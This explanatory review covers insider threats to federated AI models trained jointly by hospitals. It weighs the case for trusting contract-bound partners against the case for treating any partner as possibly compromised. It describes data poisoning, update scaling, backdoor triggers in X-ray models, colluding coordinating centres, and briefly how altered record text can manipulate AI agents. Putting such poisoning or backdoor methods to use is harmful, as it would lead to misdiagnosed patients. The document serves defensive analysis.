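# Insider Threats to AI Models Trained Jointly by Hospitals: Trust, Access Controls and Responsibility for Data

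## How hospitals train a model together and who counts as an insider

Federated learning trains one AI model across several sites that keep their own records and send only changes to the model. Hospitals have adopted it because a reliable diagnostic model needs more patients than most single hospitals treat, and because moving patient records between institutions is slow and legally awkward. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, calls medical records a classic example of the problem because there may be many patients in total, but their records are held in many separate health systems. European and American privacy laws allow hospitals to share those records with safeguards and formal approvals, but according to *Clinical AI in Radiology*, many institutions are unable or unwilling to send patient data to a central store on those terms.

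In a federation, each partner hospital trains the model on its own patients' records. A coordinating centre collects the hospitals' changes to the model, combines them and returns the new version. No partner sees another's records. If somebody at one hospital falsifies records or tampers with the computation, the damage can reach the model that all the hospitals use, and the others have little evidence for tracing the cause.

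### One training round at five hospitals

Suppose five hospitals, A to E, want a model to estimate the chance of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. *FedPneu* describes a simulation of such a project that divided 10,440 public X-rays among two to five simulated sites. A simulation starts from a ready-made folder of images, which real hospitals have to produce themselves. Two German projects give a good account of how hospitals do this. Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world federated learning in radiology*, trained a model to outline lung disease on CT scans from six university hospitals. Tölle, Garthe and colleagues (2025), in *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*, trained a model to find landmarks on heart scans from eight university hospitals.

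First, a data engineer or research coordinator searches the hospital's record system for patients who fit the study, then pulls their images from the picture archive, the database where the hospital keeps its scans. Tölle and colleagues found that naming schemes differed so much that staff struggled to pick out the right series of images for each patient, and that some archives could not export large volumes automatically. After extracting the images, staff remove or replace the patients' names and load the images onto the training platform.

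Next, someone has to label each X-ray to show whether the patient had pneumonia. In Bujotzek and colleagues' project, readers at three hospitals outlined the disease by hand. At the other three, an existing model drew the outlines and people corrected them. The machine-drafted outlines contained noticeably more separate fragments, so the hospitals were training the shared model on slightly different kinds of labels even though no one had done anything wrong.

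Extraction and labelling happen before training starts, and the remaining steps repeat every round. The coordinating centre sends each hospital the current model. The hospital's computer runs the model on the local X-rays, compares its predictions with the labels, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error. The hospital then sends the centre an update, which is the difference between the adjusted parameters and the ones the centre sent. The heart-scan project used an encrypted connection with a username and password for this step.

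The centre then averages. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, give the usual rule, in which each hospital counts in proportion to its data:

new model = old model + (w₁ × update₁) + (w₂ × update₂) + … + (w₅ × update₅)

Here wᵢ is hospital i's share of all the records. Take a single parameter whose old value is 0.50:

| Hospital | Records | Weight wᵢ | Update | wᵢ × update |
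|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 0.40 | +0.10 | 0.040 |
| B | 2,500 | 0.25 | +0.08 | 0.020 |
| C | 2,000 | 0.20 | +0.12 | 0.024 |
| D | 1,000 | 0.10 | +0.06 | 0.006 |
| E | 500 | 0.05 | +0.20 | 0.010 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1.00 | | 0.100 |

The new value is 0.50 + 0.100 = 0.60. The centre repeats this calculation for every parameter in the model, often millions of them, and sends the results back for another round. The lung project went through a thousand rounds.

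This rule does not limit the size of an update. If hospital D sent −0.90 instead of +0.06, the total would drop from 0.100 to 0.004, and a hospital with a tenth of the records would have undone nearly the whole round. The weights are also vulnerable because the centre cannot see the records to count them, so unless it has some other check, it has to accept the number each hospital reports. If D claimed 9,000 records, its weight would go from 0.10 to 0.50. Bujotzek and colleagues gave every hospital the same weight for fairness between sites, which also removes the incentive to inflate the count. In this example, equal weights would quadruple the influence of hospital E, which is small.

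Most federated learning software still combines updates by plain averaging. Of the fourteen platforms that Chen and colleagues list, eleven have no stated defence against poisoned updates. The other three offer some form of robust aggregation, which limits the influence of outlying updates.

### Insiders at the hospital, the centre and the supplier

An insider is a person with legitimate access to data or systems, regardless of motive. A radiographer with such access is an insider even if they would never falsify a scan.

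Most people who count as insiders work on the wards and in the labs. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, name radiology technicians, pathology staff, people who document care in the electronic record, clinical data analysts and research coordinators. They assume that these insiders can add or change data in their ordinary jobs but have no access to the model's code or the training computers. A radiographer at hospital D could therefore change what goes into the archive but could not write the model update. The data engineer who maintains D's training machine could probably do both.

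The coordinating centre holds no patient records to falsify, but it does hold the model. An administrator there could edit the model after the averaging step, when no hospital's weight would limit the effect of the change. In *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance*, Bottomly, Barnes and colleagues look at who holds such powers in NVIDIA FLARE, an open-source platform for federated learning. When the data are sensitive, they want both the project's administrator and each hospital's own administrator to be "highly trusted and reviewed". They also worry that the lead researcher at the hospital that developed the model may want to run new custom code at every other site, which those sites may reasonably see as a threat. If the partners allow it, that researcher is in effect an insider at all five hospitals.

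Some of the software supplier's engineers are also insiders. Bujotzek and colleagues drew up contracts that let the platform's engineers give support on site, and also had to coordinate the release of urgent fixes across the hospitals. Malicious code in one of those fixes would reach all the hospitals at once.

Computers grant permissions to accounts, so anyone who logs in with a radiographer's password can change whatever the radiographer can, and the log will show the radiographer's name. A legitimate account that someone else controls is usually called a compromised insider, and its owner may not know about it. An AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) working under a staff member's login also has that person's permissions and appears in the log under their name, but it can process many more records in an afternoon. Abtahi and colleagues note that agents increasingly coordinate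 scheduling, triage and laboratory work, and that altered text in a patient's record can manipulate an agent that reads it.

Researchers disagree about how much these risks should worry hospitals. Bottomly and colleagues consider a malicious individual inside an academic medical centre unlikely, and worry more about outside organisations that join the federation.

### Poisoning and honest error

Data poisoning means deliberately placing false or crafted examples in the training data. The crude version is to change labels. If the radiographer at D marks a few hundred X-rays of pneumonia as normal, the model learns that pneumonia looks healthy. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker subtly alters the image but keeps the correct label. Clean-label poisoning is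 harder to catch because a colleague who checks the label against the image will find nothing wrong.

Model poisoning means deliberately altering the update instead of the data behind it. In the example above, an engineer at D could produce the −0.90 by multiplying the hospital's update by −15 before sending it, without falsifying any records. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in medical language models, describes clinical attacks in which malicious insiders or outsiders inject crafted updates that bias a model's diagnoses.

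Controlling a hospital's training computer allows a stronger attack than falsifying its records. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) explains why with the function max(x, y), which returns the larger of two numbers. When x increases slightly, the output either rises by the same amount or stays the same. The gradient, the rate of change used to calculate training updates, is therefore always 0 or 1, whatever the data. Someone who can only falsify records cannot push the gradient outside those values, but someone who controls the training computer can replace it with 50. Breaking into a training computer is much harder than mislabelling an X-ray, though, so probably fewer people can do it.

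Honest error can look just like data poisoning, because a wrong label has the same effect on the update whatever the intent of the person who entered it. In the heart-scan project, the labels for the upper and lower ends of the membranous septum, a thin piece of wall inside the heart, were swapped. *Deep Learning Network Selection and Optimized Information Fusion for Enhanced COVID-19 Detection* mentions image collections that researchers assembled in a hurry during the pandemic, with inconsistent tags, and warns of doctors labelling COVID-19 patients as having pneumonia. *Trustworthy Federated Label Distribution Learning under Annotation Quality Disparity* (2026) describes how less expert annotators at some sites pull the local model well away from the truth.

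Attackers also differ in what they want the finished model to do. Some want it to perform worse for everybody. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues give the example of an attacker who feeds noisy data to a diagnostic model, which then assesses patients incorrectly. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that such damage can go unnoticed because nobody knows how good the model should have been. If a model could have reached 85% accuracy but reaches only 78% to 82%, its owner will tend to conclude that this is the best it can do.

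A backdoor is a learned fault that appears only when an input contains a particular feature. If D's poisoned X-rays all carry a small mark in one corner and the label "normal", the shared model may learn to report "no pneumonia" whenever the mark appears and to work properly otherwise. Chen and colleagues stress that a backdoored model keeps normal or even high accuracy on ordinary data, so it would pass a test on ordinary X-rays.

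To trigger some backdoors, an attacker has to get a mark onto the X-ray of the patient they mean to harm. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe another kind, in which the trigger is a property that some images already have. This kind seems more worrying for a hospital, because nobody needs to tamper with anything after training. Abtahi and colleagues sketch a hypothetical case in which an insider with access to the picture archive slips crafted images into the routine retraining of a pneumonia detector, which then misses the disease in patients from particular demographic groups. The hospital might attribute these failures to the well-documented disparities of this sort that already exist in medicine.

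### Three assumptions about a partner

Before hospitals can choose safeguards they have to assume something about how their partners will behave. The literature works with three assumptions.

A fully honest partner follows the procedure, uses true records and does not try to learn about anyone else's patients. Tölle and colleagues "assume an honest environment" because their hospitals know one another and share a research goal. On its own, this assumption gives no protection against anything described in the previous two subsections, including stolen accounts. They did not assume that honest partners' data would be accurate, however, and their own check found the swapped labels.

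An honest-but-curious partner follows the procedure correctly but may try to learn others' data. This is a real concern because model updates carry traces of the records behind them. Bottomly and colleagues warn that anyone with access to the central server could use the model and its successive updates to reconstruct or infer a hospital's data. Much of the cryptography in federated learning addresses this risk, including secure aggregation, which shows the coordinating centre only the sum of the updates. This cryptography does not protect data integrity, which means that records and labels are true and that nobody has altered them without authority. A hospital with a poisoned archive can follow the procedure correctly and still send a false update, because encryption does not check whether the underlying data are true.

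A Byzantine partner may send anything, through malice or malfunction. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues trace the name to the Byzantine Generals Problem, a puzzle about reaching agreement when some participants behave unpredictably. Abtahi and colleagues make this assumption in a federated scenario where one compromised institution out of 20 to 50 causes a shared pathology model to misread rare cancers at every hospital. This is the most cautious of the three assumptions, but defences built on it generally need most of the hospitals to be sound and the centre to be honest. An insider at the software supplier could break both conditions. Shejwalkar and colleagues similarly argue that an insider at a phone app's maker could probably control the server as well, which is outside the standard threat model.

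All three assumptions are about hospitals, but insiders are individual people. Hospital D may be a sincere partner with a signed contract and a careful board, and still send Byzantine updates because the wrong person controls one account. The other hospitals therefore cannot assume that its updates are trustworthy just because they trust hospital D.

### What the coordinating centre cannot see

Keeping records at each hospital protects confidentiality, even though the model updates leak some information. There is no central copy to steal, and nobody at the centre reads patients' files. But this also means nobody at the centre can check them. *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, says that when a system hides the training data from the organisation training the model, that organisation cannot assess the data's quality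 or even know whether it has the right format. The post adds that a malicious participant often cannot be distinguished from an honest one with poor data. Researchers have had little practice with this problem. NIST notes that the prize challenges the British and American governments ran for this technology gave entrants clean data with no poisoned records.

In ordinary training, an engineer can look through the images and remove the bad ones. Tölle and colleagues could not do that, but their hospitals could share the positions of the landmarks without sharing the scans. When they plotted the positions from all the hospitals together, the swapped labels stood out, because anatomy determines where the landmarks should lie relative to one another. A pneumonia label is only a yes or no, so it can't be checked this way. If 40% of hospital D's X-rays are labeled "pneumonia", compared with 15%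 elsewhere, D may have false labels or a large chest clinic.

Bujotzek and colleagues used automatic checks at each site to confirm that images and annotations matched and had the right format. The checks missed some invalid data, which was found only because the model performed worse at particular hospitals. Someone then had to search the data by hand. A well-made backdoor would not have caused that drop in performance. The manual search also has to take place inside the hospital, normally with help from the staff who run its systems, who are themselves insiders.

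## The case for trusting partner hospitals bound by contract

A coordinating centre may have good reasons to trust its partner hospitals even when it cannot inspect their records. Hospitals have long relied on one another's honesty in joint research. In *The future of digital health with federated learning*, Rieke, Hancox and colleagues (2020) extend this reasoning to shared models. They argue that if all the parties are trustworthy and have signed an enforceable agreement, many of the motives for corrupting the model disappear, and the partners have less need for sophisticated countermeasures. They would reserve such measures for federations too large for anyone to enforce an agreement.

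### Contracts, maintained systems and criminal liability

Shejwalkar and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google make the fullest version of this argument in a paper first posted in 2021. They were responding to researchers who assumed very powerful attackers. These researchers designed leading attacks in which the attacker controlled up to 25% of the participants, and leading defences that allowed for up to 50%. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control about 250 million phones to reach 25%.

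They argue that to poison a model trained by organisations such as banks and hospitals, an attacker has to keep altering updates over many rounds. An outsider would therefore have to break into a hospital's training computers, whose software is professionally maintained, and stay there. They do not think large data breaches show that this is feasible, because those intruders get in briefly and steal information without changing the infrastructure. Partners that colluded to poison the model would be breaking their contracts, and one that hacked the others would risk prosecution. Anyone who took these risks would need a strong incentive, probably money.

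The authors also point out, when discussing phones, that people with the skill and access to poison a model could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An intruder in a hospital network has similar options. The authors conclude that model poisoning between organisations is impractical, so they did not test it.

### The experiment on fifty organisations

Shejwalkar and colleagues did test data poisoning, in a simulation of 50 organisations that all joined every training round. Each organisation had the same number of users, meaning patients or customers. Some users were malicious and gave their organisation false data, made by swapping the labels on genuine examples. The organisation used this data without checking it. Each malicious user supplied 100 times as much data as the average user.

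The malicious users were either spread evenly across organisations or concentrated in a few. In the paper's example, each organisation has at most 50 users, and 50 malicious users are either placed one per organisation or fill a single organisation, making all its training data false. The authors plot the loss of accuracy without giving figures and call it negligible in both cases, even with plain averaging. They attribute this to honest users outweighing malicious ones within each organisation, or honest organisations outweighing the poisoned one.

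The attackers in this experiment are malicious users, a natural worry for a phone company, not employees. Patients do not label their own X-rays, so the person who could falsify thousands of labels at a hospital is a member of staff with access to the archive. The concentrated case comes close to this, because an employee who can edit a whole archive could falsify everything the hospital trains on. It is therefore some evidence that indiscriminate label-swapping at one site in 50 does little harm.

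Hospital consortia are much smaller than that. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, puts the typical number at three to six hospitals, and studies one collection of skin images in which a single centre holds 53.4% of the training data. Under plain averaging, a member with weight w can cancel everyone else's contribution by sending an update in the opposite direction that is (1 − w)/w times the size of the others' average update:

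| Federation | One member's weight | Size of update needed to cancel the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 50 equal organisations | 2% | 49 times the others' average |
| 20 equal hospitals | 5% | 19 times |
| 5 equal hospitals | 20% | 4 times |
| Largest skin-image centre | 53.4% | 0.87 times |

The difference matters most for someone who can only falsify records, because false records give limited control over the size of an update. That person would need an enormous update at one of 50 sites, but an update of ordinary size would be enough at the largest skin-image centre.

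The paper's estimate of how many participants an attacker can realistically compromise fits hospitals badly too. It allows at most 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, limits based mostly on the cost of breaking into phones. One hospital in a consortium of 20 is 5% of the participants, fifty times the higher limit. A federation would need 1,000 hospitals for one compromised member to make up only 0.1%, but by the paper's own account, federations of organisations have at most about 100 members. Its experiment on organisations avoids this problem by counting compromised users instead of organisations, but that only works if nobody can alter many patients' records at once.

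### Phones take turns and hospitals do not

Most of the paper is about phones. The server picks a small random fraction of them each round, so in many rounds it picks no compromised phone. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of phone federations largely to this sampling. They also report that under plain averaging, a single phone sending poisoned updates stops the model from learning any further once the server selects it. A hospital consortium selects every hospital in every round, so with plain averaging, its protection against model poisoning depends entirely on nobody gaining control of a training computer.

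Chen and colleagues have more recently made a similar case that researchers exaggerate the danger. Of the 14 platforms in their table, six only run simulations, and only two of the eight that can run a real federation, IBM's and Alibaba's, are listed with a robust rule. Chen and colleagues attribute this scarcity to the complexity and cost of the defences, so it is evidence of what developers think is worth building, but little evidence of whether participants are honest. The two rules named in the table, Krum and Bulyan, would not help the smallest consortia. Malkani notes that to withstand one bad participant, Krum needs at least five participants and Bulyan at least seven.

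Chen and colleagues also tested whether published attacks work in realistic conditions. They simulated 100 phones or similar devices with uneven data, computing power and connections, drew 10 at random each round, and made between 1% and 10% of the devices malicious. They report results only for backdoors. In the idealised conditions common in earlier research, several attacks worked almost every time on many datasets. In the realistic conditions, their success varied widely, and one attack reached a high success rate only while ordinary accuracy collapsed, which an operator would notice. The researchers conclude that idealised tests substantially overstate the risk, although backdoors "remain a real threat".

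This reassurance depends partly on devices being drawn at random for each round. By the authors' calculation, an attack that needs a particular device to take part in five consecutive rounds has a 0.001% chance of getting them. A compromised hospital would take part in every round, and the German lung project ran for a thousand rounds. Hospitals do have the uneven data that may have weakened some of the attacks. But on a test dataset of 67,330 hospital discharge records from Texas, an attack built around rare inputs stayed consistently effective with little loss of ordinary accuracy, even with random sampling. This is a concern for hospitals because they often join federations to learn about rare cases.

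### Institutions sign contracts but people hold accounts

The argument from contract also has a weakness that does not depend on numbers. The agreement binds the hospital, not each person with an account. Shejwalkar and colleagues ask how an attacker could break in and keep access, but a hospital data engineer already has a password and may stay for years. Data poisoning does not need lasting access anyway, because a label changed once before training starts will affect every round.

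Criminal law applies to individuals, and the fear of dismissal or prosecution probably stops most staff who are tempted. This fear works less well on people who do not expect to be caught, and it cannot deter staff who do not know their accounts have been stolen. The 2021 paper does not address how often hospital insiders alter records.

Some later work also places trust in the institution. *PPFPL* (2025), a design for resisting data poisoning in federations of organisations, assumes that fewer than half of the participants are malicious, on the grounds that large organisations have good reputations. It explicitly excludes compromised employees at the bodies that combine and verify the updates.

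There may also be more motives than the 2021 paper suggests. *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging* (2023) cites reports of pervasive fraud in health care. A participant who could make the shared model misread particular cases could deceive any hospital or insurance company that used it.

A fraud like this needs a backdoor or some other targeted error, and Shejwalkar and colleagues measured only general loss of accuracy. They acknowledge in an appendix that simple label-swapping can insert a backdoor even into a model with state-of-the-art defences. They also cite an experiment in which one attacker made a model trained with plain averaging misclassify a single chosen example every time. *Secure yet fragile*, a study of medical image models, found that backdoors under plain averaging succeeded on up to 99.93% of the triggered images in one dataset and 100%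 in another. Even if the 2021 experiment's findings about general accuracy are right, a consortium could still have no protection against an insider who wants one group of patients misdiagnosed.

### How defenders of trust can reply

The best reply to the point about individuals is that the contract influences their behaviour through the hospital. If a hospital has to pay for the harm its false data causes, its managers have a reason to restrict editing rights, keep logs and investigate anything odd. Employers handle most other staff misconduct this way. The reply only works if the agreement contains such duties, and *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics* observes that the literature rarely discusses the legal frameworks these consortia use.

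Defenders can also cite an experiment with more realistic proportions. Bi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, trained detectors for spam text messages and malicious Android apps while poisoning the data of up to 5% of participants, equivalent to one hospital in 20. Accuracy fell by no more than 0.14%. This is better evidence against the complaint about consortium size than the 50-organisation experiment, at least for consortia of 20 or more. But the result concerns general accuracy, and spam filtering may be a poor guide to reading X-rays. For model poisoning, Bi and colleagues treated only attacks on up to 1% of participants as practical, and a single hospital exceeds that share in any consortium of fewer than 100.

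Malkani's results provide another argument for trusting partners. The study made each hospital in turn the attacker, then compared the outcome with a run that left that hospital out. When the largest skin-image centre attacked a model protected by robust aggregation rules that count hospitals equally, losing its honest data lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points, and the attack itself lowered it by only a further 2.3 to 3.8. Excluding this centre as a precaution would therefore have caused most of the same loss. But this argument applies only to consortia that already use robust aggregation, which is the kind of safeguard that trust is meant to make unnecessary. Even with robust aggregation, the attack itself lowered accuracy by 16.1 to 25.1 points when the rules gave the centre extra weight for its data.

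*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) presents an attack aimed mainly at federations of phones, and acknowledges that banks and hospitals are harder to compromise or impersonate. It leaves the question of how someone might realistically attack them to future work.

Guarding against partner hospitals can also make the model less accurate. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues on small photographs, plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy and Krum only 46.9%. But norm-bounding, which shrinks any update larger than a set limit, also reached 86.6%. In the five-hospital example, if that one parameter were the whole model, a limit of 0.20 would shrink hospital D's −0.90 to −0.20. The round's total would then be 0.074, compared with 0.004 without the limit and 0.100 if D had been honest. A limit like this would not reliably stop a backdoor, but it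 reduces accuracy so little that trusting the other hospitals seems a poor reason to omit it.

### What changed after 2021

The trusting view soon appeared in general accounts of the field. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) describes security as a less serious problem among organisations, because adversaries are less likely to compromise them, and cites experiments in which poisoning had only a minor impact. Later work has weakened the claim that poisoning does little harm more than the claim that break-ins are unlikely. *XFED* (2026) found model poisoning very effective against plain averaging in a simulated federation of organisations, a case the 2021 paper had ruled out as impractical. That result shows how much harm an attacker could do after gaining control, but not how likely an attacker is to gain it.

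Peter Kairouz and Daniel Ramage, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, have since worked on ways to rely less on trust. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), which they also co-wrote, calls for participants' computers and the central server to check each other's software by attestation, which is hardware-backed evidence that a remote computer is running a particular program. Ramage and others at Google now have a system based on secure hardware in production for the company's phone keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind to offer privacy guarantees that outsiders can verify.

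Both papers are mainly about phones and aim to protect users' privacy, not to prevent poisoning. Hospitals could still borrow the idea. A partner could then provide evidence of what its training computer had run, whereas today it can only promise. That evidence would make it harder for an engineer to alter an update unnoticed, but it would not show whether the X-ray labels were correct.

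## The case for treating any partner as possibly compromised

Shejwalkar and colleagues thought attacks on hospital federations impractical mainly because an outsider would have to break into a hospital's training computers and stay there. Abtahi and colleagues start with hospital employees, who do not need to break in. For their analysis, published in January 2026, they reviewed 41 studies from 2019 to 2025 and used them to build eight hypothetical attacks on health-care AI.

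### What an ordinary job allows

The assumed insider is someone like a radiology technician, who knows roughly what kind of model the hospital uses and can add or change only the data their job already covers. This person cannot reach the model's code, the training computers, or the software that later runs the model on patients.

Abtahi and colleagues concentrate on insiders with routine access because they consider such access the most feasible way to poison data. A hospital may have only a few engineers who can alter a model update, and it can watch them closely. But people who can add or change an image work in every clinic and laboratory that supplies data, and the hospital can't lock them out without stopping its own work. Their activity also looks normal in a log, since adding images is part of their job.

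Health-care workers seem to agree about who can alter training data and who can reach a model's parameters directly. Chang, Liu and colleagues surveyed 106 American practitioners for a review of health-care AI security, also titled *SoK* but separate from the review of medical language models. On a scale where higher numbers mean more feasible, respondents gave practitioners 4.78 for altering the data and 3.25 for reaching the parameters. Cloud companies scored high on both, at 4.92 and 4.69. Only one of the 106 was an IT administrator, though, so these are mostly the impressions of nurses, pharmacists, managers and doctors.

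Abtahi and colleagues also claim that ordinary staff have the technical ability to carry out such attacks. This is harder to accept, because although changing a label from "pneumonia" to "normal" takes no skill, making an X-ray with a hidden pattern does. A technician could, however, get the images from someone else.

*SoK* considers five motives: harming patients from a particular group, sabotaging the hospital's AI, undermining a rival health system, ideology and personal gain. Rivalry is less plausible than personal gain in a federation, because the saboteur's own hospital receives the same damaged model. *SoK* cites an American case in which prosecutors charged 193 people, including 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, over health-care fraud that caused $1.6 billion in losses. The review does not link the case to tampering with AI, but the case suggests that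 some people with clinical access will cheat for money.

### False images in a radiology archive

One of the eight is the picture-archive attack, in which an insider adds crafted X-rays to a training set so that a pneumonia detector learns to miss the disease in one group of patients. Abtahi and colleagues believe that 250 to 300 of these X-rays are enough in a set of a million images, or about 0.025%. The insider leaves the genuine records unchanged. Once the hospital uses the retrained detector, some patients in that group get treatment late or not at all.

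An overall accuracy check could easily miss an attack that targets one group of patients. Suppose 2,000 patients have pneumonia, 100 of them belong to the targeted group, and the detector used to catch 90% of cases in every group. If it now catches only half the cases in the targeted group, its overall rate falls from 90% to 88%.

Even if somebody does look at the group separately, they would first have to rule out innocent explanations. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) found that a chest X-ray model wrongly cleared women, patients aged 18 to 40 and Black patients more often than others, with no sabotage involved. The labels may also be poor. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) discusses X-ray collections whose labels came from software that read radiologists' reports. When researchers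 compared some of those labels with radiologists' own annotations, the "no finding" label scored as low as 0.76 out of 1. With data like that, an investigator cannot separate a model's bias from the bias in its training set, and deliberate false labels would be only one of many possible causes.

Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested a simpler version of this attack. They took a public collection of 26,684 chest X-rays, chose one group of patients by age or sex, and changed between 5% and 100% of that group's pneumonia labels to "no finding". The resulting models missed more pneumonia in the chosen group while overall performance held up, and for several groups the bias also appeared on X-rays from other collections.

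The attack was not always precise. When the researchers falsified the labels of girls and women up to age 20, the model missed pneumonia mainly in boys and men of the same age. They call the attack undetectable because overall performance did not reveal it, but a hospital could have detected it by measuring missed cases separately for each age and sex, as they recommend. They did not test the effect of falsifying a few hundred labels among a million images, or test the attack in federated training. The experiment therefore supports what Abtahi and colleagues say about the kind of harm more than it supports their numbers.

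Evidence also suggests that some groups would be hard to target. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which a quarter of the positive cases in one group were mislabelled as negative. The model mostly recovered, because it learned what the disease looked like from the correctly labelled patients in the other group. The damage was greater when the model could easily tell the two groups apart from their images. An insider targeting one group would therefore do the most harm if its patients' scans looked different from everyone else's.

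### One compromised site among 20 to 50

In the pathology scenario, an attacker controls the training computer at one of 20 to 50 institutions and sends poisoned updates that make the shared model misread rare cancers everywhere. Most of the harmed patients are therefore at hospitals where nobody did anything wrong.

This takes more than a technician's access, so Abtahi and colleagues give the attacker in a federation control over updates as well as data. In practice, that attacker would be an engineer or someone who has stolen an engineer's account, so we can learn little from the scenario about the routine job access that worries them most.

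Rare cancers are probably a good target for an attacker because no hospital sees many of them. Suppose each of 20 hospitals has four cases a year, and the model goes from missing one of the four to missing two. Each hospital sees only one extra mistake a year, which a pathologist would put down to a difficult case, but 20 more patients a year get the wrong result across the consortium.

Even if somebody added up the mistakes, they would still have to find the source without inspecting the partners' data. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) calls this obstacle "federation opacity". Abtahi and colleagues think tracing the compromised site would require forensic analysis of the model's parameters, which they say current health-care federations do not perform. They also think privacy law makes the search even harder.

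The paper is inconsistent about the defence. In its scenario, the poisoned updates get through even though the centre uses robust aggregation, yet it later recommends robust aggregation as the main defence against this same attack. Robust aggregation may still be worth having, since it could stop cruder attacks, but a consortium that takes the scenario seriously can't rely on it alone.

### Where the estimates come from

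The 41 studies contain real experiments, but these took place in laboratory conditions and often used standard collections of everyday images. Abtahi and colleagues make clear that none of the eight scenarios describes a documented incident. They rate their confidence in five scenarios, including the X-ray and pathology attacks, as medium and in the other three as low. A medium rating means that the support comes from similar studies in related fields. No scenario gets a high rating, which would have required direct support from studies relevant to health care.

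The paper estimates that a hospital would need 6 to 12 months to notice the false X-rays, and that the pathology federation would need more than a year. These figures are expert judgement, and nobody timed a real detection. The paper's summary still lists the 6 to 12 months among its empirical findings, which contradicts the paper's own note on method. Elsewhere, the paper gives the general estimate as 6 to 24 months or 12 to 24 months. It seems safest to conclude only that detection would probably take a long time.

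Abtahi and colleagues also did not attack any working hospital system, and the defences they propose are untested in clinical use. The biggest gap is that they never estimate how likely an insider is to attempt an attack. Their closing claim, that poisoning in clinical AI is a matter of when and not if, goes well beyond their evidence. Shejwalkar and colleagues mostly asked whether anyone would manage an attack, while Abtahi and colleagues ask what would happen if someone did. A consortium could reasonably believe both that an attack is unlikely and that it would go unnoticed for months.

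### Staff at the coordinating centre

None of the eight scenarios puts the insider at the coordinating centre, and many defences against poisoning don't consider an insider there either. *FLAegis* (2025), which filters out malicious updates, assumes the centre is trustworthy, and *FedSurrogate* (2026), which targets backdoors, assumes nobody has compromised it. *Blockchain-based Federated Learning with SMPC Model Verification Against Poisoning Attack* (2023), a design for health care, warns that hospitals could receive a faulty shared model, but the attacker it describes intercepts the model on its way back to them.

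The centre's staff could do more harm than anyone at a single hospital. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a dishonest centre could bias the model, ignore some participants, insert a backdoor or tamper with the model to make patients' data easier to extract. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) adds that a compromised centre could work with a compromised participant by giving that participant's updates extra weight.

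The hardest of these to detect would be leaving out a hospital. In the five-hospital example, suppose E is a children's hospital and an administrator at the centre drops its update, then averages the other four. The parameter comes out at 0.595 instead of 0.600. The other hospitals would have no reason to notice, and if this happened every round, the model would learn nothing from E's patients. Staff at E might see that the model reads their X-rays badly, but they would partly expect that because their hospital is small and its patients are unusual.

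Robust aggregation does not protect against a compromised centre, because the centre applies the rule. Secure aggregation does not either, because an administrator can still change the total. Bottoni and colleagues therefore have each hospital attach a cryptographic signature to its update. The signatures can be added together like the updates, so any hospital can check the combined result against the combined signature without seeing the others' contributions.

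That check shows that the centre added the updates correctly, but not that the hospitals sent honest ones. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) proposes a different check, which uses two servers that do not collude, and gives hospitals as an example of participants who follow the procedure. Its guarantee fails if a server colludes with some of the participants. Defences against dishonest hospitals often depend on an honest centre, and vice versa, so an engineer at hospital D and an administrator at the centre could get past both kinds by working together.

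Some designs guard against both at once. One, by Kasyap and colleagues, spreads the work over two or more servers and stays secure as long as one of them is honest. It runs up to ten times faster than ELSA, an earlier system with comparable guarantees, but a consortium still has to run more than one server and encrypt every update.

### What suspicion costs and what it catches

The main objection to all this is that precautions hamper a consortium every day, while the attack may never come. One drawback is lower accuracy. Kasyap and colleagues describe the trimmed mean, a form of robust aggregation that drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest equally. In the five-hospital example, it drops D's +0.06 and E's +0.20 and averages the other three to get 0.10. If D sends −0.90 instead, the rule drops that and still gets 0.10, so the attack has no effect on this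 parameter. But the rule drops E's value in both cases. If that value is high because E's patients are different, the model learns less about them, and the consortium may have invited E for exactly those patients. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues also mention research on federated search-ranking systems in which the defences lowered performance when nobody was attacking.

Precautions also cost money and damage goodwill. Abtahi and colleagues want hospitals to run several different models side by side and have clinicians review the cases where the models disagree. They have not worked out the computing costs or how many alerts staff would have to handle. In a federation, they would have data stewards watch for the hospital whose local model causes the most disagreement and investigate it as a possible source of poisoning. A hospital with unusual patients could repeatedly come under suspicion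 through no fault of its own, and since it joined voluntarily, it might well leave.

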